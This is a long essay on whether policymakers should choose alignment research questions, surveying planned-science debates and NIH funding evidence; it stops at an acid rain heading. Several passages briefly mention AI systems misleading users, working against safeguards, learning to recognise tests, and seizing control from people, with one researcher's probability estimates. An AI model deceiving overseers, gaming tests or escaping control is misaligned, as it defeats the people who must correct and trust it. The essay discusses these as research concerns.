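# Should policymakers set the questions that alignment researchers work on?

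## Who chooses research questions, and who should

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. This is difficult because developers train these systems instead of writing out the rules they follow. Training rewards outputs that look right, and a system can learn to produce such outputs without learning to do what its developers wanted. Some researchers build tests to catch a system misleading its users. Others study a model's internal computations, design safeguards that would hold even if the model worked against them, or try to prove mathematically that a system will stay within bounds.

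AI companies, philanthropic foundations, universities and governments fund alignment research, but nobody reliably tracks the total. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) estimated that it was below $400 million a year worldwide. He added $100 million for the government institutes that test advanced AI systems to Stephen McAleese's estimate of at most $176 million from philanthropies, industry and academia, then left a generous margin for error. By comparison, investors put $131.5 billion of venture capital into AI start-ups in 2024. Governments supplied more than a third of the money Fox could account for, though their institutes do much besides alignment, and they have opened new programmes since he made the estimate in March 2025. Officials also employ some of the researchers and write laws that require certain tests, so they affect what people study even when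 they don't fund it.

### Five levels of choice

People who argue about whether governments should "set the questions" often have different decisions in mind. Suppose a minister worries that AI systems will deceive the people supervising them. She chooses a budget if she gives £50 million a year to alignment research as a whole, and a problem if she reserves the money for research on deception. She chooses a method if she funds only researchers who look for deception in a model's internal computations, and not those who look for it in the model's behaviour. She chooses a project if she picks one university's team over another's, and a measure of success if she declares that the programme will succeed once a detector catches 95 percent of the lies in a fixed set of examples.

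These decisions call for different knowledge. How much to spend on alignment research rather than hospitals is a political judgement, which alignment researchers have no special competence to make. Choosing the better of two research teams requires knowing them. Institutions also divide the decisions differently. A legislature may set only the budget, while at DARPA, the US defence research agency, a single programme manager picks both the goal and the teams. The measure of success attracts the least public argument, but it can override the other decisions. A laboratory that must catch 95 percent of the lies in a fixed set will build detectors for lies of that kind, regardless of the goal stated in the call for proposals.

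### Planned science and its critics

The modern argument began in Britain in the late 1930s. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, held that hunger, disease and war persisted because of outdated political and economic systems, and that science could help end all three if society organised it for that purpose. His essay *The Social Function of Science* (Bernal, 1938), which preceded his 1939 book of the same title, called the starving of useful research "but one step removed from the starving of man".

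The book also rests on the premise, which Tyabji (1999) brings out in *Science or Society?*, that whoever funds scientists already has ends, and the research serves them. In Bernal's day, the chief end was the growth of industrial production. On this view, all science is directed, and a society chooses only whose aims direct it and whether to acknowledge them. The physicist Harvey Brooks, quoted in *Science Policy and Its Myths*, later made much the same point without drawing on Marxism. He said that science is planned either consciously or as a by-product of decisions people make for other reasons. Bernal thought scientists already worked to a common purpose through advice rather than orders, and he did not picture officials issuing instructions to laboratories. The Spectator (1949) summarised his position as a belief that research should be "to some degree centrally, but democratically,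 planned".

The essay does not explain how a planner would recognise a good question. Bernal conceded that making discoveries lies outside scientific method proper, that "we have no science of science", and that science should bring changes nobody can predict. A planner can therefore set a budget and name a problem, but has little basis for choosing methods or projects. A second objection comes from the Soviet Union, whose government backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko against the geneticists and shut down genetics for about 25 years. A state that directs research can make a mistake and also control the posts and journals scientists would need to correct it.

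The physical chemist Michael Polanyi came back from a 1935 visit to the Soviet Union appalled by its attempts to direct science, and he built the opposing case over two decades. In its best-known statement, *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962), he asks the reader to imagine a team assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Giving each helper a share of the pieces to assemble in a separate room would fail, because few of any one person's pieces fit together. Having a supervisor direct every move would limit the team to the supervisor's own speed. The best arrangement is to let the helpers work in sight of one another, so that whenever one fits a piece, the others can see what has become possible.

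Science works the same way, according to Polanyi. Nobody knows the end result in advance, so research can only proceed step by step. Each step goes best when the person most competent to take it decides on it, and that competence is spread across thousands of specialists. They still share common standards, because each can judge the fields next to their own, and these overlaps connect even distant fields such as astronomy and medicine. Polanyi welcomed public money so long as those standards guided it to what he called the growing points of science. In terms of the five levels, he would let the public decide how much to spend and leave nearly everything below that to scientists.

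Polanyi offered two pieces of evidence. In January 1945, months before the first atomic bomb exploded, he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme, and neither could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. His second example was a mild official attempt to coordinate research. In the summer of 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed government money to British universities, asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and thought the result vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent out seven recommendations for new schools of research. One was for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi held the chair of physical chemistry, mentioned it to him.

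Polanyi drew more from the Royal Society story than it supports. A list with no money attached is about the weakest form of direction available, so its failure is little evidence about what happens when a funder pays. Fehér argues in *Science and Liberalism* that his jigsaw comparison shows at most that outside direction is unnecessary. To support the further claim that direction does harm, Polanyi compares science to a living organism that meddling can injure, and he relies on a sharp division between pure and applied science that he never proves. Fehér cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who found that military and commercial problems helped advance even Newton's theory of gravitation.

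For alignment research, two of Polanyi's qualifications matter more than these gaps. He excluded the work of industrial and government laboratories, where many alignment researchers work. He also accepted that scientists may willingly apply their talents to a public task in an emergency. His efficiency claim is about the progress of science as a whole, with no deadline. Someone who thinks a particular problem must be solved before AI systems become too capable for people to oversee wants a specific result by a certain date, and the jigsaw argument does not show that letting scientists choose their own problems is the fastest way to get it.

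### Public money, private choice

In the United States, the engineer Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, proposed a compromise that shaped funding for decades. In *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the president, Bush argued that new medicines, weapons and industries all draw on a stock of basic knowledge, which he called scientific capital. He thought universities and research institutes add most to it because they feel the least pressure for immediate results. But universities and colleges spent only $31 million on research in 1940, against $309 million for industry and government, and their income from endowments and donations was shrinking. He therefore proposed that the government fund research through an agency with stable funds, while the universities and institutes kept control of their own policies and staff and of the scope and methods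 of their research. He accepted more government direction in defence, where he wanted a civilian body with the power to start its own military research.

The premise most open to attack is that useful results will follow if the government pays and waits, which Bush asserts more than he argues for. The bargain also proved hard to keep, according to an address by Alan Waterman, the first director of the National Science Foundation, which grew out of Bush's proposal. In *The Changing Environment of Science* (Waterman, 1965), reprinted in the anthology *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, he roughly calculated that 80 percent of American money for basic research came from funders with a practical mission, such as the Department of Defense. Only 20 percent supported research for its scientific promise alone. He observed that administrators can justify mission-related work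 more easily, so it survives at the expense of other research when budgets tighten. He did not want to end mission funding, because he expected total support for basic research to collapse without it. This leaves science in an awkward position, since politicians will pay for it mainly if they can attach a purpose to it.

Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought scientists should help judge the purposes set for research instead of resisting them. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (Weinberg 1963), he criticised expert panels. A panel of oceanographers knows which oceanographers are good, but it will always conclude that oceanography deserves more money, because "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Weinberg therefore distinguished internal questions, which specialists can answer, from external ones. The internal questions are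 whether a field is ripe for progress and whether its people are competent. The external question is why society should pay for this field and not another. He proposed three criteria for answering it: the value of the technology the research serves, the research's value to human welfare, and its scientific merit, which he measured by how much it illuminates neighbouring fields. He also wanted every panel to include people from neighbouring fields.

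Weinberg then graded five fields. Molecular biology got an A+ for scientific merit. High-energy physics had superb people and plenty to do, but it scored badly on all three external criteria and used up talent that other fields needed. Manned space flight did no better. Nuclear energy, his own field, did well, though he admitted he was not impartial. The behavioural sciences are the most interesting comparison for alignment. Weinberg judged them deeply relevant to human life and staffed by able people, most of whom did not see how to attack the central problems. He was content for their budget to stay tiny until they had better starting points. Many people would describe alignment research in similar words, and they could still disagree about whether such a field should get little money until it matures or a lot to help it mature. Weinberg's criteria don't resolve that disagreement.

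Weinberg himself identified the main problem, which is that the bearing of one science on another often becomes clear only long after the discovery. Nobody watching the first experiments on nuclear magnetic resonance could have guessed that chemists would use it to work out the structure of molecules. He proposed exempting cheap research from the external tests and applying them only where science makes large demands on society. He dismissed as overrated the hope that an unrelated field would happen to solve a practical problem.

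Victor Weisskopf, then director-general of CERN, the European physics laboratory, raised a different objection. In *Two Open Letters*, his 1964 exchange with Weinberg, he accepted all three external criteria and Weinberg's definition of scientific merit but reached the opposite verdict on high-energy physics. He argued that research on the structure of the proton and neutron could not be remote from the rest of science, because they are the basis of all matter. Weinberg replied that few other sciences were waiting for the answer in order to proceed. Both were distinguished physicists who agreed about the criteria and most of the facts. With external criteria, scientists have to give reasons that outsiders can examine, which has some value, but someone still has to weigh those reasons and decide.

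### Use, understanding and democracy

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes argued that whether research seeks understanding and whether it seeks usefulness are separate questions. Bush and Polanyi had both treated the two aims as opposite ends of a line. Niels Bohr, working out the structure of the atom, sought understanding with no use in mind. Thomas Edison sought a working light bulb and had little patience for theory. Louis Pasteur wanted both. He studied fermentation to help producers whose batches were spoiling, and he helped to found microbiology. If much of the best science looks like Pasteur's, a government can name a practical need without driving out fundamental work. Stokes wanted funders to combine scientists' judgement of what is promising with a political judgement of what is needed.

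Alignment research belongs in Pasteur's quadrant, since nobody can make a powerful system trustworthy without understanding how it works, and few would study the matter if such systems posed no practical problem. But the scheme sorts research by motive, and the funder's motives can differ from the investigator's. Waterman had already noticed that in mission-related basic research, the funder hopes for something useful while the investigator follows the problem wherever it leads. The same experiment then belongs in two quadrants. A grant applicant can also move a project between quadrants by rewriting its stated purpose. Stokes shows that research can be directed at practical problems and still produce deep understanding, but this leaves open how a funder could tell whether a given programme is doing both.

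In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argued that no list of important questions exists independently of human interests. The world contains endless truths, almost all of them not worth knowing, and some are significant because people care about them, for practical reasons or out of curiosity. Scientists therefore have no special authority over what matters. Kitcher thought that letting voters pick research projects would produce a tyranny of the ignorant, so he described an ideal deliberation instead. Representatives of different viewpoints learn from experts what research might achieve and from one another what each of them needs, then revise their preferences and agree on priorities. Experts then estimate which projects would best serve those priorities. Kitcher called science "well-ordered" when its actual agenda matches what such a deliberation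 would have chosen.

Kitcher offers that conversation as a standard, not a procedure, and no parliament has ever held it. A minister can invoke it to defend almost any priority, because nobody can check what the ideal deliberators would have said. Weinberg's worry about panels also applies to the experts who tutor the citizens. In alignment research, the people best able to tell citizens how dangerous a future system might be, and which research would help, often have salaries that depend on the answer.

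### The line between science and politics

Each of these proposals assigns some decisions to scientists and others to politicians, which assumes that the line between them is clear. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn argued in 1983 that scientists draw the line themselves, and draw it differently for different opponents, a practice he called boundary work. His leading example was John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall described science as practical and grounded in experiment when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when arguing against engineers, who could also claim to be practical and experimental. Both descriptions were partly true, and each served to win authority or money from a particular rival.

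Making an AI system do what people intend involves engineering, but it also requires deciding whose intentions count and what to do when they conflict. Researchers can claim authority over these decisions by calling them technical, and officials can claim it for the state by calling them matters of national security.

In a 2001 article, the political scientist David Guston described boundary organisations, which work between science and policy and meet three conditions. They produce something both sides can use, such as a report, a standard or a test. They involve both scientists and policymakers, along with staff who mediate. And they answer to each side separately, so they lose if either one withdraws. Guston thought this double accountability kept them stable, because neither side can take control of the organisation without destroying what makes it useful. The UK AI Security Institute,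 a government laboratory that employs researchers and answers to ministers, may qualify. The theory would predict trouble when an organisation answers to only one side, for instance when a minister can rewrite its remit and researchers have no comparable power.

Daniel Sarewitz and Roger Pielke proposed a way to judge whether these ways of choosing questions produce useful research. Their 2007 article treats research as a supply of knowledge and decision-makers' needs as the demand for it. They judge a programme by whether it produces relevant information and whether the intended users can use it. Even relevant research may go unused if those users lack the power, skill or incentive to act on it. They developed the idea with climate science in mind, where governments had funded a large amount of research without much inquiry into who would use it. The approach works best when users know what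 they need, which is only partly true for alignment. A regulator today can say which tests would help with the systems on the market, but the people who will have to supervise much more capable systems cannot yet say what they will want to know.

### What counts as improvement

To judge whether governments choose well, one has to compare the research they bring about with the research that would have happened otherwise, the counterfactual. Money confuses the comparison, because a government that directs research usually pays for it too, and extra money helps even when someone spends it badly. The two effects can be pulled apart. Write *V* for how much a body of research does to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, *B* for the resources and *Q* for the questions studied, with 0 for the world without the government's intervention and 1 for the world with it. Then

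V(B₁, Q₁) − V(B₀, Q₀) = [V(B₁, Q₀) − V(B₀, Q₀)] + [V(B₁, Q₁) − V(B₁, Q₀)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the money, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of the direction. Government direction *improves* the choice of questions when the right-hand bracket is positive and *distorts* it when the bracket is negative. Suppose a field's work is worth 10 units on its old budget. With new money it would be worth 18 if researchers chose the questions, but it is worth only 14 because officials choose them. The money adds eight units and the direction removes four, so the programme adds four units overall even though it distorts the research. If the legislature would never have paid for undirected work, as Waterman feared, then the field could not have gained the eight units without losing the four.

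The counterfactual in this definition is research steered by company managers, foundation staff and academic fashion, not researchers following their curiosity. A government can improve on that without being especially wise. Nobody can observe *V* directly, least of all for research on systems that do not exist yet, so in practice the evidence is indirect: whether researchers changed topic and from what, what they stopped doing, whether anyone used the results, and whether a finding still held once the systems had changed.

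Critics suspect governments of pulling research towards questions that are measurable and near-term. A programme that must report progress every year favours questions that yield a score, but a score can rise without any improvement in the property it is meant to measure, as when a model learns to recognise the test. Near-term questions concern the faults of systems now on sale rather than those of systems that could outwit their overseers. Ministers leave office and budgets expire, and Waterman observed that easily justified research outlasts the rest, which suggests how governments can pull research this way without anyone intending it.

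The third suspected pull is towards whatever is politically prominent. Weinberg remarked that the prestige a country earns from an achievement depends as much on publicity as on the achievement itself. Something similar has happened in AI. At the G7 in 2026, governments put child safety first among AI risks, and the ministerial declaration covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but left out loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or shut down an AI system.

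None of these pulls necessarily distorts research. A field full of vague speculation may need measurable questions, and faults in today's systems may be the best available models of faults in future ones. Problems sometimes become prominent because they do real harm. Whether a pull makes research worse depends on what work it displaced.

### Positions on alignment now

Fox is among those who want governments to do more. He proposes a Global Alignment Fund, initially backed by governments, to address dangers on the scale of national security. He calculates that the world's alignment budget would grow almost tenfold if the 11 countries that had set up or promised safety institutes each contributed 1 percent of their public research spending. His arithmetic is plausible. Those countries have a combined output of about $60 trillion, and if they spend around 3 percent of it on research and governments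 supply a fifth of that, 1 percent of the governments' share is $3.6 billion a year. He argues that companies racing one another will underinvest, that research funding provokes less political resistance than regulation, and that policymakers would learn something they need to know even if a large effort failed.

Fox wants governments to choose the budget and the problem, and he leaves the remaining levels open. He mentions a "CERN for AI Safety", an international laboratory that would also have to choose methods and projects. Bernal's argument supports going that far, since companies already direct most of the field towards their own ends, and public direction would replace those aims with ones that are at least open to debate. The argument against it is that there is no agreed method for aligning systems more capable than people. In 1952 the United States launched a large effort to control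 nuclear fusion because experts thought success was much closer than it was, and Weinberg cited this as an example of how such judgements go wrong. A laboratory built around one approach to alignment could repeat the mistake.

Others would have governments fund research without directing it, in the spirit of Bush. The purest form is a tax credit for companies that invest in alignment research, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has suggested and which is also on Fox's list. Officials would not choose methods or projects, but they would still choose the problem, because they would have to define what qualifies as alignment research, probably in language that company lawyers helped to draft. A credit also rewards firms for work they would have done anyway, and it leaves the questions to the people whose incentives worried Fox. Grants to universities avoid this last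 problem, but they rely on the expert panels that Weinberg distrusted.

A third group, made up of some of the people who brief governments on AI risk, argues that this debate misses the main obstacle, which is a lack of political will that more research will not fix. They point to measures that companies already know about but do not take. SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gives its best-scoring company 35 percent and calculates that a company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would score 59 percent. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has said that he once expected the problem to need brilliant insights, but now sees some 40 fairly easy steps that would remove much of it if companies had the time or willingness to take them.

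Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, has estimated how political will would affect the chance that AI systems seize control from people. He put it at about 45 percent in a world like the present one, where perhaps ten people inside each company push for safety measures, and at about 7 percent under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. He later raised the lower figure to 19 percent. Few of the people who could bring about such an agreement have considered the danger. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on governing AI, about 7 percent raised loss of control and under 1 percent mentioned human extinction or anything comparable. Yet by a 2025 count, American AI governance had 3.6 researchers for every advocate. People who hold this view want at least one advocate for every researcher.

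In Sarewitz and Pielke's terms, the argument is that the supply of research has outrun its use. The argument is persuasive for measures that already exist but weaker for alignment research in general, and its proponents concede that nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than people. Greenblatt's numbers are one person's judgement, and he attributes part of an agreement's benefit to the extra time it would allow for technical work, so on his estimate research and political will appear to be complements. Political action also carries a risk. The policy writer Dean Ball, who takes the prospect of superhuman AI fairly seriously, argues that governments that act early are likely to lock in bad rules.

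The people who hold this view also want researchers to produce demonstrations of AI systems behaving badly that a minister can grasp in one meeting, studies of which arguments change officials' minds, risk-modelling methods that regulators can hold companies to, and ready-made safety tools that any laboratory could adopt. Some of this work would be useful whoever asked for it. But choosing a demonstration because it persuades ministers means choosing a research question for its political effect. In that case, advocates and researchers would themselves be steering research towards prominent topics, without any minister having asked them to.

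## Biomedical research: what it costs to move scientists to a chosen topic

Bernal and Polanyi argued about planned science with almost no measurements. Biomedicine now provides some, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds both topics that scientists propose and topics that it has picked itself. The agency spends around $50 billion a year, according to Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues (2025) in *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide*, and keeps records of who applied for what. Economists have used those records to estimate how far money moves scientists from their own topics, and to examine whether lobbyists influence which topics the agency picks.

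### Open grants and targeted calls

The open system dates from 1945, the year of Bush's report. Ginexi recounts in *Who Decides What Science Gets Done* that two NIH staff members wrote to the dean of every American medical school to ask for applications, and that within a year the agency had awarded 264 grants at 77 universities. The system still follows two principles, according to *NIH Peer Review* by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso. Scientists initiate the research, and other scientists review it. An applicant can propose anything that fits the agency's broad mission. A panel of specialists scores the proposal, which then competes for funding from one of the NIH's institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute. Applicants who fail can revise and resubmit.

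The NIH issues targeted calls, known as requests for applications. For each one, it publishes research objectives, reserves money for them and convenes a review panel for that call alone. Applicants get one attempt and can submit a rejected proposal only to the open competition. In one call, the NIH asked for new technologies for studying the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. The NIH chooses the budget, the problem and sometimes the method, while scientists still devise the projects and other scientists rank them.

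NIH staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they sometimes issue these calls because Congress wants research on a subject, but more often to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, when he directed the National Institute of Mental Health, said that calls can also support risky work that ordinary peer review might reject.

Chronic fatigue syndrome shows how a gap can persist. Officials told researchers for decades that good applications would get funded, according to *The Hunt for More Funding For ME/CFS*, an article on the patient website Health Rising. The researchers then submitted 18 applications and won four grants, but the NIH still expected to spend $1 million less on the illness in 2021. A small field submits few applications and wins little money, so scientists have little reason to join it. An open competition can leave such a field small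 indefinitely, even if nobody decided that it should be.

### The price of a small change of topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they work on. He formed 20.2 million pairs of scientists and targeted calls for applications from the 2000s, and recorded whether each scientist applied to each call. On average, the chance that a scientist applied to a given call was 5.47 in 10,000.

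To measure how far a call lay from a scientist's past work, he used the software with which PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, finds related articles. It gives each topic *j* in a document *x* a weight, then multiplies the weights for two documents and adds up the results:

w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j))

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

Here *f* is how often the topic appears across all documents, and λ depends on how many times this document uses it. Two texts score as similar when both often use the same rare terms. If the λs are equal, a shared term found in one document in 10,000 counts 100 times as much as a term found in one in 100.

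Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depended on this similarity and on the call's purse (the total money on offer). Rival applicants complicate the estimate, because a call may attract many people at once for reasons the data do not record, and their applications then look like an effect of the money. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's chance of applying, added up the predictions for everyone else to get the number of rivals that scientist should expect, and repeated the estimate with that number held fixed.

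His figures allow a worked example. Take a call whose purse is one standard deviation larger than average, the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely values spread. The larger purse raises the chance that a given scientist applies by 4.11 in 10,000, from 5.47 to 9.58. A topic one standard deviation closer to the scientist's past work raises it by 17.5, to about 23. The larger purse can therefore make up for a topic that is farther away by

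4.11 ÷ 17.5 ≈ 0.23 standard deviations.

The purse would have to be more than four standard deviations above average to make up for one standard deviation of distance. Even the 0.23 figure overstates the effect of money, because a larger purse also attracts more rivals. When Myers leaves the expected number of rivals out of the estimate, the same increase offsets only 0.15. In the versions built like the first, the result ranges from about 0.18 to 0.31 depending on how he scores similarity. Topic matters several times more than money in all of them. The effect of similarity also rises very steeply among the closest scientists. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the closest 1 percent has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

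Myers calculates that a scientist would need about four times the expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work. In the abstract of his 2018 draft, which Marginal Revolution posted in *The elasticity of science* (2018), he puts the difference at an extra $1 million a year. An outsider would hardly call a change of that size a new subject. One of his illustrations starts with a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys, and a project one standard deviation farther away would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys.

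The NIH pays far less than four times as much for targeted work. Successful applicants to targeted calls received first-year awards about 9 percent larger than those of winners of open grants in the same research area and year, or 22 percent larger when Myers compared grants to the same scientist. On an award of about $417,000, 22 percent is roughly $92,000. At $1 million per standard deviation, and ignoring any difference in the odds of winning, that premium would move a scientist by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. So a typical call probably does more to find scientists already close to the topic than to bring in people from elsewhere.

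### Why moving is expensive

Some of the cost is equipment, since a single instrument in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000. Other obstacles are harder to price. Scientists' specialised knowledge loses value when they leave a subject, and many prefer their own problems. The physicist Mark Raizen, who changed fields in mid-career, told Physics Today, in *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot*, that he found it hard to leave his old field because he had "inertia, funding, reputation, and knew the people in the field". Unrestricted money from his endowed chair let him try something new, and he needed no expensive equipment.

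Myers's price may also include compensation for working on an unattractive topic, in addition to the distance moved. If the NIH issues calls to fill gaps, it is asking for work that scientists have so far avoided, perhaps because the problems are dull or intractable. Moving them the same distance to an attractive topic would then cost less. Myers acknowledges that pressure from Congress could bias the estimate the other way, since disease groups tend to lobby for scientifically promising subjects.

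The price also changes over time. Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants*, an interview with Michael Lauer, who ran the agency's external funding from 2015 to 2025, reports that the NIH once funded 60 percent of applications and now funds 10 percent. Scientists who expect the open competition to reject nine in ten applications have more reason to answer a call for proposals outside their specialty than those in Myers's data did. The Covid-19 pandemic led many researchers to change topics quickly, and at least two vaccines had proved more than 90 percent effective within 11 months of the virus's discovery. The National Academy of Medicine's *Biomedical Research COVID-19 Impact Assessment* credits decades of mostly public research with making those shifts possible. The episode supports both Polanyi's exception for emergencies and Bush's claim that practical work draws on a stock of earlier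 knowledge.

### Whether targeted grants are worth the extra

Costly redirection can still be worth the money if the research is productive enough. The published version of Myers's paper concludes that the additional cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. The 2018 draft found costs and benefits "quite similar", so the size of the advantage evidently depends on the analysis.

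The raw averages show why this cost is hard to pin down. Before applying, scientists in the two kinds of competition had almost identical records, with about 17 papers each as first or last author, the positions that usually indicate the main contributors. Afterwards, applicants to targeted calls published an average of 10.3 such papers, 14 percent more than the 9.0 for open applicants. That difference is within the range of the 9 to 22 percent premium on the awards. The groups also did different work, since 60 percent of the targeted applications involved human subjects, compared with 38 percent of the open ones, and such studies may produce papers at a different rate.

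Myers tried to separate the effect of winning a grant from the quality of the applicant by using how far each application fell from the funding line. With his full set of controls, winning either kind of grant raised the average prestige of the journals a scientist published in by about 7 percent, with no detectable difference between the two. This is decent evidence that directed work was not second-rate by biomedicine's own standards. It is little help in judging whether the NIH picked better questions than scientists would have, because a paper on a neglected disease counts the same as a paper on a crowded one, even though the benefit of a targeted call is supposed to lie in the difference between them.

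Scientists may not stay with the new topic either. According to a summary of the draft by the American Council on Science and Health, a US advocacy group, many returned to their main interests when the funding ended, and Myers thought lasting change would need much larger and more sustained investment.

### Paying people and leaving the topic to them

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, funds selected scientists without asking them to commit to a project. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years at a time, tended to be lenient at the first review, and phased out support for those it did not renew. An NIH grant usually requires a detailed plan and a renewal application within a few years. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared what scientists produced under the two systems.

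The study compared 73 biomedical researchers whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked mainly on NIH money. Ordinary NIH grant-holders would have been a poor comparison for people of that standing. The study estimated each person's probability of an HHMI appointment from their career so far, then gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the appointees. It compared how each group's output changed over time, which removes any constant difference between the groups.

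By the study's preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI scientists also had more failures. They published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. The subject terms attached to their papers also changed, which suggests that they had begun new lines of research.

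HHMI's selection of scientists may explain the results. HHMI looks for people who are about to do outstanding work, and its reviewers can read letters and judge ideas that never show up in a publication record, whereas weighting can match scientists only on what the data contain. Azoulay and colleagues cite the flops as evidence against this explanation, since a committee that merely picked rising stars should not have produced more of them. But in their figures, flops grew no faster than total output, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. A mixture of better people and bolder projects would explain that about as well as bolder projects alone.

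The appointment also brings prestige, which may attract citations, and a lot of money. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* puts the funding at about $1 million a year, compared with $700,000 for the Pioneer Award, the NIH's own scheme for funding people instead of projects. The study therefore measures the combined effect of freedom, patience, status and money. It supports giving proven scientists long grants that allow for failure, but it doesn't show how much of the 96 percent comes from letting them choose their questions.

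The NIH's open grants also give scientists less freedom to choose their questions than the rules imply. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, and Pierre Azoulay defend open competition against "top-down dictates", but they also observe that many scientists apply for money to finish research they have largely done already, because reviewers prefer predictable results (Flier and Azoulay, 2025). No official picks those topics, but the review process still selects for questions with predictable answers.

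### Lobbying for a disease

Patients' groups have long lobbied Congress for research on particular illnesses, and critics say this rewards well-connected groups over urgent needs. Hegde and Sampat tested that criticism in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015), using data on 955 rare diseases, including cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease, from 1998 to 2008, according to NYU Stern, where Hegde teaches. They estimated spending on each disease by searching grant records for keywords, then checked the results against the NIH's own figures for 33 diseases.

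Diseases with more lobbying received more "soft earmarks", passages accompanying the annual budget in which members of Congress ask the NIH to study something without legally requiring it to. Diseases with more soft earmarks also tended to receive more money, but only through the special grants that direct funds to particular diseases, which make up less than a third of the NIH's grants. The researchers found no such link for grants awarded through open competition. NIH staff confirmed to Myers that the requests influenced funding in this way, and said that visits and phone calls from congressional staff often reinforced them.

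The NIH can also dilute a request from Congress. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for research on the virus, and NIH staff put a Zika vaccine into a call for countermeasures against a long list of pathogens, which more laboratories could work on.

Lobbying rose with the burden of a disease, not only with wealth or connections, and it was more likely to be associated with a change in funding where the scientific opportunities were better. Hegde and Sampat suggest that lobbyists may therefore be giving Congress useful information, and that their influence does not necessarily distort research. That seems fair, but a correlation between lobbying and grants doesn't show which projects lost out on funding. It would also miss serious illnesses that have no lobby because their patients are too few, too sick or too poor to organise.

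### Applying the evidence to alignment

The finding most likely to hold for alignment is that scientists respond more to how close a topic is to their current work than to how much money is offered. A funder hoping to recruit mathematicians and economists, as the UK's Alignment Project does, should expect more from describing problems in terms those people already use than from adding 20 percent to the grant. But applicants can adopt a funder's vocabulary without changing their research, and a measure like Myers's, which compares texts, would record the new wording as a change of direction. A programme could therefore look successful even if many of its projects had only been renamed.

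The $1 million price probably does not apply to alignment research. It comes from established scientists with specialised laboratories who were choosing among closely related biomedical topics. Much alignment research needs computing power, which a newcomer can rent, and the field is too young for many people to have spent decades on one approach. Doctoral students have less existing work to abandon than professors do, so a dollar spent training them may produce more new research than a dollar spent persuading professors to switch topics. But a number theorist who takes up AI oversight makes a much larger change than a vaccine researcher who switches viruses, and the NIH data do not show what such a large change costs. Biomedical scientists who turned down an NIH call could usually apply for another NIH grant, whereas many of the people a government would like to recruit for alignment could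 work for an AI company, whose pay no grant is likely to match.

Targeted alignment grants may not attract unusually productive people, even though Myers concluded that the NIH's do. The NIH can choose from many experienced scientists and judge them by long publication records. Few people in alignment have such records, and researchers there disagree about which results matter, so papers and citations are a poor guide to who is productive. This shortage of proven researchers also makes the HHMI model hard to copy directly. A government could appoint outstanding people from neighbouring fields and trust their judgement, but some would return to their old subjects if they were free to. It could instead require them to work on alignment and let them decide how. The government would then be choosing the problem, but it could still offer HHMI's long horizon and tolerance of failure. That seems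 worth trying where one important result would justify many failures.

The evidence on lobbying is the least reassuring for AI. Earmarks reached only a minority of NIH grants because open competition protected the rest. A government that creates an alignment programme has already restricted the topic, so political pressure can affect all of the programme's money unless it has a similar protection. Rare-disease groups could also point to patients, and officials could check their claims against data on deaths and disability. Nobody can count the victims of AI systems that do not exist yet, and some of the groups best placed to lobby over which AI risks to study are companies that sell AI. Officials will therefore find it harder than the NIH did to tell useful information from self-interest.

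## Acid rain, the 1.5 °C limit and the International AI Safety Report: questions put to expert panels

A government can pay scientists to study what it wants studied, as the NIH does. It can also ask a group of experts what is known about a problem and what is missing. Such an assessment doesn't require anyone in the field to change topic, but researchers may start new work so that the panel will cite it, and funders may treat the panel's list of gaps as a list of things to pay for. Governments have commissioned assessments of this kind on acid rain, on global warming of 1.5 °C and on the safety of advanced AI. The acid rain assessment came with half a billion dollars for research and finished after Congress had passed the law it was meant to inform. The 1.5 °C assessment had no research budget, yet many climate modellers reorganised their work around it within three years.

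### A ten-year study of acid rain

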